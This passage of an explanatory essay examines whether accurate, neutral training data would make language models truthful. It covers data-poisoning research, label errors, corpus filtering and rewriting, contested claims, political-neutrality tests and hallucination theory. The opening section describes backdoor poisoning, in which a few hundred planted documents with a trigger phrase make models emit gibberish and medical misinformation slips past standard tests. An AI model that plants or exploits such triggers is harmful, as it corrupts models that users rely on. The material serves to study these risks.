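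*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Each document had an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

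The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Because the number an attacker needs stayed about the same as the corpus grew, a limit on the percentage of bad data gives little protection. The machine check of 10% of a corpus would probably include about 25 of the 250 documents, but they would change the measured rate far too little for anyone to notice.

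The experiment is limited as evidence about truth. Producing gibberish after a secret phrase is much simpler to learn than a false belief, and many commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. In a related test, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues trained models on data containing a very small share of medical misinformation. These models repeated harmful medical errors more often than models trained on clean data but scored about as well on standard medical tests, so a developer could not have detected the problem from test scores alone.

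Planted text can also shift a model's preferences. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports experiments in which planted public discussion favoured one of two entities. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the promoted entity 55.3% of the time when trained on clean data. That rose to 58.3% when planted text made up 0.001% of tokens and to 73.9% at 0.1%. After fine-tuning on example answers, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest (709 million and 1.3 billion parameters).

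A fact-checker might find no fault with such planted text, since a hundred posts calling one brand nicer than another are a matter of taste. It is also hard to say how much planted text is safe. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data depends on how far it is into training as well as on its size.

### Errors in small, careful data sets

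Even commissioned labels, which are far easier to check than web pages, contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% for the test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. For these estimates, software flagged doubtful labels and people reviewed them.

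Later work found similar error rates in tests for language models. Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key. Ettinger and colleagues note that on some tests, models' error rates level off near the rate of labeling error. At that point, many of a model's remaining "mistakes" may be due to errors in the key.

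Errors in an answer key matter for any rule that sets a pass mark. Suppose a government buyer requires 95% correct answers on 500 questions, and 6% of the answers in its key are wrong. A system that answered every question correctly would score 94% and fail. But at five minutes per question, one person could recheck all 500 and correct the key in about a week, so a strict accuracy requirement is realistic for data of this size.

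### Selecting text instead of checking it

Developers can't check everything, so they choose text by traits that are easier to observe, such as its source. They can block a list of known bad addresses, as the Olmo 3 team did, or, more strictly, accept only approved sites. Among the Chinese collections, those that emphasise trusted sources, quality filtering or Chinese-specific collection were much cleaner than the broad web crawls, though none was free of spam.

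A source list can remove a site known for invented news in a single step. But it leaves in the errors on approved sites, and it relies on the editors of those sites and whoever writes the list to judge what is true. A very strict list also leaves little to train on, since Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 2.5 billion of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix.

Some of the selection happens before the developer sees any data. Paris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page that Common Crawl never fetched. If the crawler collected a forum post denying a massacre but not a historian's rebuttal, cleaning the data will not restore the rebuttal.

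Quality classifiers select text differently. The one for Olmo 3 was trained to distinguish ordinary web text from chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms, so it gives higher scores to text that resembles a helpful answer. This removes a lot of junk, but a calm, well-organised denial of the massacre might score higher than a survivor's clumsy but accurate blog post. The classifier's standard of quality comes from the forum's users and the chatbots that wrote many of the examples.

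Most languages get even less checking than this. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, drew on web data in 1,811 languages. According to *Apertus* (2025), they applied quality and toxicity filters only in the 20 languages with the most resources. In the rest, they used the text as they found it because there was so much less of it. A rule requiring accurate data in every language would be hardest to meet in languages where developers have the fewest tools and the least text to spare.

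Other projects select text by copyright status. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) contains about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains eight terabytes of similar material. Selecting this way excludes most of the ordinary web and removes much of the legal risk. Developers also have to find out where each text came from, which would help them meet the EU's documentation duties.

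A licence doesn't show whether a text is accurate. A medical handbook from 1911 is free to use, but much of its advice was abandoned by doctors long ago. The Dutch project behind *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) selects web pages by searching them for licence notices. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* notes that Wikipedia's terms, which require anyone who adapts the text to share it under the same licence, conflict with the project's rules. Because selection depends on copyright law and what each publisher chose to allow, the filter can exclude an encyclopedia and accept a permissively licensed blog full of mistakes.

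### Automated fact-checking

A language model with a search engine can check individual statements. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that splits an answer into separate facts and searches the web for evidence on each. The system agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Of 100 disagreements the researchers examined, they judged the system right in 76. Models have improved a great deal since, so the more useful question is how accurate a checker would have to be.

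A corpus of 10 billion documents with 20 statements each contains 200 billion statements. If 2% of them were false, a checker that is right 95% of the time would flag 3.8 billion false statements. It would also flag 9.8 billion true ones, so 72% of its flags would be wrong. If the developer deleted every document with at least one flag, it would lose 64% of the documents that contain no errors.

At 99.9% accuracy the method looks much better. About 95% of the flags would be right, and the developer would lose only 2% of the accurate pages, but the method would still produce 200 million wrong verdicts. If each check cost a tenth of a cent, the total would be $200 million, which a large company could afford.

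The checker could plausibly be 99.9% accurate on boiling points and capital cities. That accuracy is much less plausible for ordinary web text, because personal blogs are the largest class of page and no reference work records whether a blogger's train was late. The checker therefore needs a third verdict, "cannot tell", and the developer must decide what to do with all the pages that receive it. When a statement does have a reference, the checker compares it with other texts, often from the same web, and so tends to accept whatever most of them repeat. The people who choose the references and train the checker therefore end up judging what is true.

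### Rewriting the corpus

A developer can have a model rewrite a faulty page instead of deleting it. Developers already do this often, mostly for reasons other than truth. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, an English corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion generated by software. *UltraX* (2026) takes a lighter approach and edits pages programmatically. Rewriting can make text more useful for training. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that a small model scored 41% on a set of mathematics questions after extra training on filtered and rewritten pages, compared with 32% after training on the best unrewritten set.

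In June 2025, Elon Musk announced a more ambitious plan for his company xAI. It would use a new version of its chatbot Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He did not explain how Grok would decide what counted as an error.

Rewriting the 9.3 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 pool at $1 per million tokens would cost about $9 million. A harder problem than the cost is that the model doing the rewriting can correct only what it already knows or can look up. It might change the population on the 2015 municipal page to the current figure, or to a plausible but invented one. It might rewrite the forum post to acknowledge that the massacre took place, which would be accurate but would leave the next model with one fewer example of how deniers argue. It should leave the fire in the novel unchanged if it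 recognises the text as a novel.

Rewriting also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 pages describe the same battle and 30 give the wrong date, with few of them making the same mistake. A model trained on these pages will probably learn the right date. But if the model used to rewrite them has learned a wrong date, it can put that date on all 1,000 pages. Judgements that thousands of authors made separately, with different mistakes, would then depend on one model and the company that trained it. The result is also harder to check, because disagreement between sources is one of the main signs of an error, and the rewritten pages would all agree.

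## Who decides what is true or neutral when facts are contested?

Anyone can check a boiling point in a standard handbook, but sources disagree about many other statements, sometimes because one source is wrong and sometimes because the dispute isn't about a fact. A legal duty to be accurate has a clear meaning in some of these disputes and almost none in others.

### Four kinds of contested claim

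Some people deny facts that the evidence has settled, such as the well-documented massacre denied in the earlier example's forum post, or the warming of the climate. "Accurate" has a clear meaning for such claims, because denying them doesn't change the evidence.

Other questions are open because evidence is still missing. On 9 April 2021 the fact-checking site Snopes rated as "unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later another fact-checker, PolitiFact, rated it "false". Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, attribute the difference to timing. Each rating could have been right on the day it was published. An accurate text about such a question reports what people knew at a given date and how sure they were, so a corpus can contain both articles without being faulty, as long as it keeps their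 dates. The US truth-seeking principle, which requires models to acknowledge uncertainty, suits this kind of claim.

States also disagree about territory. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and calls it Russian, while Ukraine and the UN General Assembly regard it as Ukrainian. China claims Taiwan, which has its own elected government. Anyone can check who controls each place, but whose territory it is depends on whose recognition and which legal rules count. Many lawyers would say that international law gives a right answer for Crimea, but a Russian regulator would not accept it. A developer required to use "accurate" maps would therefore have to show Crimea as Russian in Russia and as Ukrainian in Ukraine. Developers can avoid much of this problem by attributing claims. Both sides can accept the statement "China regards Taiwan as part of its territory", although Chinese rules may still prohibit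 adding that Taiwan's government disagrees.

Value judgements are the fourth kind. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts whether climate change is occurring with whether to tax carbon. Evidence about emissions and costs bears on the tax, but two people who agree on all of it can still disagree about who should pay. An opinion about the tax is neither accurate nor inaccurate, though a text can report accurately who supports the tax and why, and a collection of texts can be balanced between the two sides.

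| Kind of claim | Example | Does "accurate" have a clear meaning? | What a checker can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact that some deny | A documented massacre | Yes | The correct statement |
| Incomplete evidence | A recent, unexplained death | Only as of a date | What was known then, and how surely |
| Matter that states define differently | Crimea, Taiwan | For who controls a place, but not for whose it is | Attribution to each state |
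| Value judgement | A carbon tax | No | Attribution, and balance between views |

Real sentences often mix these kinds. "The carbon tax, which has not cut emissions, is unfair" contains one claim to check and one to attribute. People also disagree about which kind a claim belongs to. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues read a two-sided answer about school vouchers and objected that there were not two sides, because supporters of vouchers "are wrong". Whoever sorts the claims therefore decides much about how they are treated. A test of "mainstream perception", like the one in the Chinese standard, needs no sorting, since there can be a mainstream view on claims of all four kinds.

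### How far human judges agree

Professional fact-checkers rarely contradict each other about a claim that both have checked. Lee and colleagues compared more than 22,000 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022. They found 749 Snopes claims with a close match at PolitiFact, and the two ratings were identical in 69.6% of these cases. Most of the 228 differences came from the rating scales, a different emphasis or slightly different claims. The researchers counted only one real contradiction, which concerned a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose his citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, and PolitiFact took it to include every American.

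Fact-checkers agree much less on how false a statement is. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (2023), Markowitz, Levine and colleagues compared the Washington Post's and PolitiFact's ratings of statements Donald Trump made during his first term. The Post grades falsehoods with one to four "Pinocchios", and PolitiFact uses six levels from "true" to "pants on fire". For the 109 statements with both ratings, the correlation was 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. The two nearly always agreed on the most blatant falsehoods, but the Post's grades for statements PolitiFact rated "half true" looked almost random. When Trump said he had won awards for environmental protection, the Post gave him four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated the claim half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

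Markowitz and colleagues also report near-complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. That result is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the Post's database contained only false and misleading statements. Any statement the Post had checked and found true would be missing from the database, and 22.6% of the statements that PolitiFact rated half true or worse were missing.

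Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found a similar pattern in fact-checks of statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. Only about one statement in ten was checked by both the Post and PolitiFact. They agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but much less often on statements in between. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put their overall agreement at a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

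Whether fact-checkers agree also depends on the topic. In an older comparison that Lee and colleagues summarise, three fact-checkers agreed on the existence of climate change but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only one assessed the influence of racism.

All these figures come from claims that professionals had already selected as checkable. PolitiFact, for example, doesn't check opinions. A web corpus is full of sentences that no fact-checker would choose, so agreement across the whole corpus would presumably be lower.

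Untrained people agree less. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets volunteers attach corrections to posts. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared the volunteers' verdicts with those of users who replied to posts with links to professional fact-checks. The two groups agreed on 80.2% of the posts both judged, and more often on misleading posts than on sound ones. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), paid online workers rated the truthfulness of political statements. Their agreement was between 0 and 0.15 on a scale where 0 again means chance-level agreement.

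Some of this disagreement comes from a lack of information. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) reports that raters who looked for evidence, or read evidence others had found, reached a clear consensus on many more items. More evidence should help with the first two kinds of claim, but it is unlikely to settle who owns Crimea or whether a tax is fair.

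Persistent disagreement among annotators is a problem for developers because training software usually needs one label per item. China's annotation standard has an arbitrator record a final decision. This works for factual questions, such as the date of a battle, but if the annotators disagreed about values, the data set will store the arbitrator's opinion in the same format as a fact.

### What happened when DeepSeek removed contentious text

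A developer can also try to avoid contested claims by removing them from the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-V2 and described the result in an appendix to its May 2024 technical report. The team filtered "contentious" content, such as values influenced by regional cultures, out of the pre-training data so that the model would not pick up subjective biases. The report did not list the topics or give a test for what counted as contentious.

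The model then did slightly worse than its competitors on tests tied to a particular culture. The team's example was the moral questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier. It thought these questions mainly reflected American values. Three well-educated annotators independently answered 420 of them. Each annotator agreed with each of the others, and with the official answer key, on roughly 40% to 70% of the questions. DeepSeek concluded that the answers were contentious and that its filtering explained the lower scores.

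The first conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for the second is weak. The company did not report training a second model on the unfiltered text, so something other than the filtering may have lowered the scores. The exam questions are also less subjective than they seem. Each describes two actions and asks which is clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards in the United States as of 2020. That is an attributed question, which a survey of Americans could in principle answer. The annotators may have disagreed because they had different values or didn't know what most Americans think.

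If the filtering did cause the drop, the case shows that removing contested material can make a model worse. A model trained on little text about what people in some region believe will probably describe their beliefs badly, even to a user who only wants a description. Someone also has to decide what is contentious. In this case the company decided, and its attempt to keep values out of the data required a value judgement. A filter like DeepSeek's may well make data more objective but less diverse, and China's Article 7 calls for both objectivity and diversity.

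### Is neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue, partly on philosophical grounds, that no developer can build a politically neutral model. They say neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. The political centre isn't neutral either, since moderates hold positions of their own. Staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. And no one can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's true intentions are hidden.

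People with opinions wrote the training data and rated the example answers. Models also generate words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight methods. Four apply to a single answer. A model can refuse to answer, offer related information instead, present all reasonable views, or label its answer as slanted. Three apply to a whole system, which can give every user the same answer, match its slant to each user's, or declare its slant. The last applies to all the AI systems in use, which can be neutral as a group if their slants differ enough.

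Each approach has drawbacks. Refusing to answer is fair and safe, but it may prevent members of a minority from learning their rights. Presenting all reasonable views informs people better, but it makes answers long, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. It can also lead to "both-sidesism", in which a weak position looks as credible as a strong one.

The case against perfect neutrality is convincing, but it doesn't show that neutrality is useless as a goal. No thermometer is perfectly accurate, but one that is off by a tenth of a degree is still better than one that is off by five. The argument does count against a result standard such as the neutrality term in the US Energy Department's contract clause, which nobody can meet if it is read literally. A duty to reduce slant would be easier to defend, provided that someone can measure it.

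### Measuring slant by asking people

Political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth asked Americans to compare anonymous answers from different models for partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements by 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 topics. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as favouring Democratic views. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral to participants, and OpenAI's the most slanted. Adding a short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly for Republicans.

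People can find out that readers from both parties see the same lean in a model's answers, or that one line of instructions reduces it, without knowing the developer's intentions. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can verify neutrality. However, a perceived slant isn't necessarily an error, because readers may see a correct answer as partisan when it concerns a settled fact that one party tends to deny.

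Stray and colleagues turn the idea into a definition. For each answer, let *s*₁ be its average approval among people on one side of an issue and *s*₂ its average approval on the other, both from 0 to 1. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer has higher approval on one side without having lower approval on the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest difference between *s*₁ and *s*₂.

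The researchers tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues that depend on values, such as abortion and gun control. They took the prompts from real Reddit posts, some calm and some angry. Five models answered as they normally would. GPT 5.4 also wrote answers for each side and a balanced answer with a paragraph from each side. The table gives average approval across all the issues.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
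|---|---|---|
| GPT, writing for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, writing for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's normal answers show why the definition of neutrality needs the frontier. They pleased both sides almost equally, but the balanced answers pleased both sides more. Equal approval alone is a poor standard for neutrality because an answer that everyone dislikes to the same degree would meet it.

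The balanced answers scored only about 0.06 lower on each side than answers that took the reader's own side. On some issues the loss was much greater, for example 26% among conservatives on abortion. The scores themselves are also modest, since 0.5 means that people neither approved nor disapproved.

These results partly settle a disagreement about what users want. Andrew Hall of Stanford, quoted in Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, said people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party, but Fisher and colleagues cite research in which people prefer models that reinforce their views. In the data above, people approved most of answers on their own side, but by a small margin, and they rated balanced answers almost as fair.

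### Wikipedia's approach

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with the same problem for more than twenty years. Under their "neutral point of view" policy, they must state uncontested facts plainly and attribute opinions and seriously contested claims to the people who make them, rather than present them as facts. To avoid false balance, they must give views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, so a fringe theory gets little or none.

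Under these rules, an article states that the massacre took place, and if it mentions the deniers, it describes them as people who reject the evidence. It reports that Russia claims Crimea and that Ukraine and the UN General Assembly reject the claim. It attributes the case for a carbon tax to the economists or parties that make it. Attribution turns the third and fourth kinds of claim into the first. A checker can't establish whether the tax is unfair, but can use a newspaper archive to establish whether the opposition leader called it unfair.

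Even with attribution, editors have to decide which sources are reliable and how much space a view deserves, and they argue about both at length. A writer can also use attribution to mislead. "Some historians believe that the massacre took place" may be literally true, but it wrongly suggests that other historians doubt it, so the policy also tells editors not to present facts as opinions.

A legal duty of attribution would suit a chatbot's answers and the example answers that developers commission for fine-tuning. It would not suit pre-training data, because bloggers and reviewers state their opinions without attribution. A developer could at least label each document with its author and date, so that the model would be trained on opinions with their sources attached.

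### How developers test for neutrality

AI companies already run tests much like the paired prompts in the Energy Department's clause. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one that works as follows:

1. The testers choose a contested topic, such as healthcare policy, and write two matching requests, for instance for an essay supporting the Democrats' approach and one supporting the Republicans'.
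2. The model answers each request.
3. A second model, the grader, reads both answers. It judges whether they have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused either request.
4. The testers average the results over all pairs.

Anthropic tested models for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores for two newer models, 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

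OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different design, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. A grader model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal prompts shifted the answers most. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

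OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 1,000 were political, for example, nearly a tenth of those could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to international conflicts. The researchers wrote 61 invented scenarios, such as a war crime or an act of aggression, and swapped which country was the aggressor. Seven open models classified each act legally, rated its severity and argued for each side. A grader scored the differences between paired answers from 0 to 15. Because two long answers always differ somewhat, the researchers also tested fictional countries and uncontested pairs such as France and Germany for comparison.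 Every model's paired answers differed more when the countries were in conflict or tension, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The largest average differences were for China and Taiwan (5.33) and for Russia and Ukraine (5.24), the sort of dispute in which states define the facts differently.

### Weaknesses of the tests

A paired test measures whether a model helps both sides equally when asked to, not whether its ordinary answers favor one side. Claude's newer models scored 95% and 96% on Anthropic's test, but in the survey by Stray and colleagues, liberals approved of Claude's default answers somewhat more than conservatives did. A vendor could truthfully report the first result to a federal agency and omit the second.

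The choice of topics also affects the score. Both companies concentrated on American politics, and Anthropic gave every pair equal weight, regardless of how much the public cared about it. Stray and colleagues found that some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, hardly follow the liberal-conservative divide. The language of the test matters too, so a model that passes in English may lean in Korean. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that the language of a political test can shift a model's measured position considerably, especially on economic questions, and that the wording of the instructions can also shift it.

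Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* warns that technology executives will in effect decide the ideological direction of their models until better measuring tools exist. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions for its test, so outsiders can at least rerun it with their own topics. It has also invited three outside organisations to review how its models handle political conversations.

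The grader is another model, which may have leanings of its own. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. The problem may be smaller in paired tests, because comparing two answers is easier than classifying one article.

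Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. High agreement shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but not that they are right, because models trained on much the same web pages could share a slant. Using 1,350 pairs largely cancels out random errors but would not remove a slant the models share.

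Graders can also understand "even-handed" differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. In *Poli-Bias*, the grader came fairly close to human judgement on randomly chosen pairs. Its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.81 between two people. When the sample also included pairs chosen for their difficulty, the grader's kappa fell to 0.50, while the humans' fell only to 0.75.

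The most serious weakness is that a grader that rewards equal depth and equal evidence mishandles settled facts. It will mark a model down for writing a strong essay arguing that the massacre happened and a weak one arguing that it didn't, even though the evidence is unequal. OpenAI therefore penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Both conditions are sensible, but someone must decide which claims meet them before the test begins.

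The same problem is worse with approval scores. Suppose 95% of people who accept the evidence approve of a plain statement that the massacre took place, but only 5% of deniers do, while 40% of each group approve of the vague answer "accounts differ". Each group prefers a different answer, so both answers can lie on the frontier, and the rule of smallest difference selects the vague one. This happens even if deniers are only 4% of the population, because the formula weights the groups equally. Stray and colleagues kept to value questions, where this problem does not arise. They expect their criterion to encourage factual answers in factual disputes too, but have not tested that.

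## Would accurate training data make a model truthful?

Accurate training data would prevent some of a model's errors but would not make the model truthful. A model can invent a birthday even if it was trained only on true statements. Models can also answer correctly despite training on a good deal of false text. Truthfulness also depends heavily on how the developer fine-tunes the model and how testers score it.

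### Why a model trained on true text still makes errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that pre-training can lead to hallucinations even if every statement in the data is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

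The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this quiz without extra training, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let |V| be the number of possible valid statements and |E| the number of possible errors. The model "accepts" a text if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. For any model trained on error-free data:

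error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and the quiz error rate is the share of quiz items it misjudges. |V|/|E| is small for facts like birthdays because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of training text they make up. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

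Both ways of failing the quiz lead to false output. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects valid statements, it gives each of them very little probability. But a calibrated model must give rejected texts as a group a total probability equal to their share of the data, so most of that probability goes to errors.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It therefore misjudges about half the quiz, and the formula gives an error rate near 100%. Misspellings, by contrast, are rare because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn.

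Other errors come from the model's design. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. Language models read tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counts them reliably, so false text about spelling probably wasn't the cause.

### Birthdays that appear only once

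Developers can estimate how often facts missing from a corpus would come up by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. Turing's method estimates that the next such statement has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

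A base model, which has only been through pre-training, imitates this pattern if it is calibrated. It gives dates for people whose birthdays it has never seen, and 364 out of 365 of those dates are wrong, so it errs on about 20% of birthday questions. The number of people who appear once in the training data indicates how many others are missing from it, though the people who appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

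The exact theorem subtracts some small terms. With *N* statements and a singleton rate *sr* (the share of statements whose fact appears only once), it holds with at least 99% probability that:

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For 100 million statements and a perfectly calibrated model, this gives 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. The theorem also shows that some calibrated learning method would keep the rate at or below about 20.1%, so the bound is tight for a large corpus. For one million statements, the correction grows to nearly 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%.

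None of these errors come from false data, so deleting every false birthday from a web corpus would not remove them. Kalai and colleagues also conclude that removing errors from the corpus and adding examples of "I don't know" would not resolve most hallucinations. This supports the FTC's decision not to treat hallucinations as deceptive in themselves.

### How far the proof reaches

The theorem assumes that training statements are random samples and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them. If users mostly ask about Einstein, they will see fewer errors. A complete civil register would break the sampling assumption, because every birthday would appear once and none would be missing. The proof also doesn't explain why models invent references, because real books and articles are usually mentioned many times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the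 reason is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

Experiments support the general pattern. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also fine-tuned language models on biographies and found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucinations by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The repetition made the models overconfident about facts they had seen, which left less probability for invented ones. Developers routinely remove duplicates to improve their data, which may make a model less truthful.

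The theory uses an unusual definition of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that it counts a statement as a fact if the source of the data could produce it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination. They also show that, within this framework, any model that produces statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone won't prevent this.

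Their result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where anyone who has learned the rules can work out that 572 is less than 120,523. The theory therefore applies well to arbitrary facts but much less to answers that a model can derive.

Whether hallucinations are inevitable depends on what a system may do instead of answering. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model hallucinates on some possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers never hallucinates if it says "I don't know" to everything else. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) adds two more examples from a lecture by Kalai, a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly and one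 that repeats random true statements from its data. Nobody can build the perfect model, and the other two systems are nearly useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that what matters in practice is how many questions a system can answer correctly without hallucinating.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model has no way to detect when its words lack any basis, and so can't tell when to abstain. This seems too strong, because *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, and developers have already used such signals to reduce errors.

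### Tests that reward guessing

Fine-tuning can teach a model to admit uncertainty, but common tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked each answer simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors, with over three quarters of its answers wrong.

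Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. They also tried to reduce errors by having each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives percentages of all 4,326 questions, calculated from the published scores. The models abstained on the rest.

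| Model | Correct, normal answers | Wrong, normal answers | Correct, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
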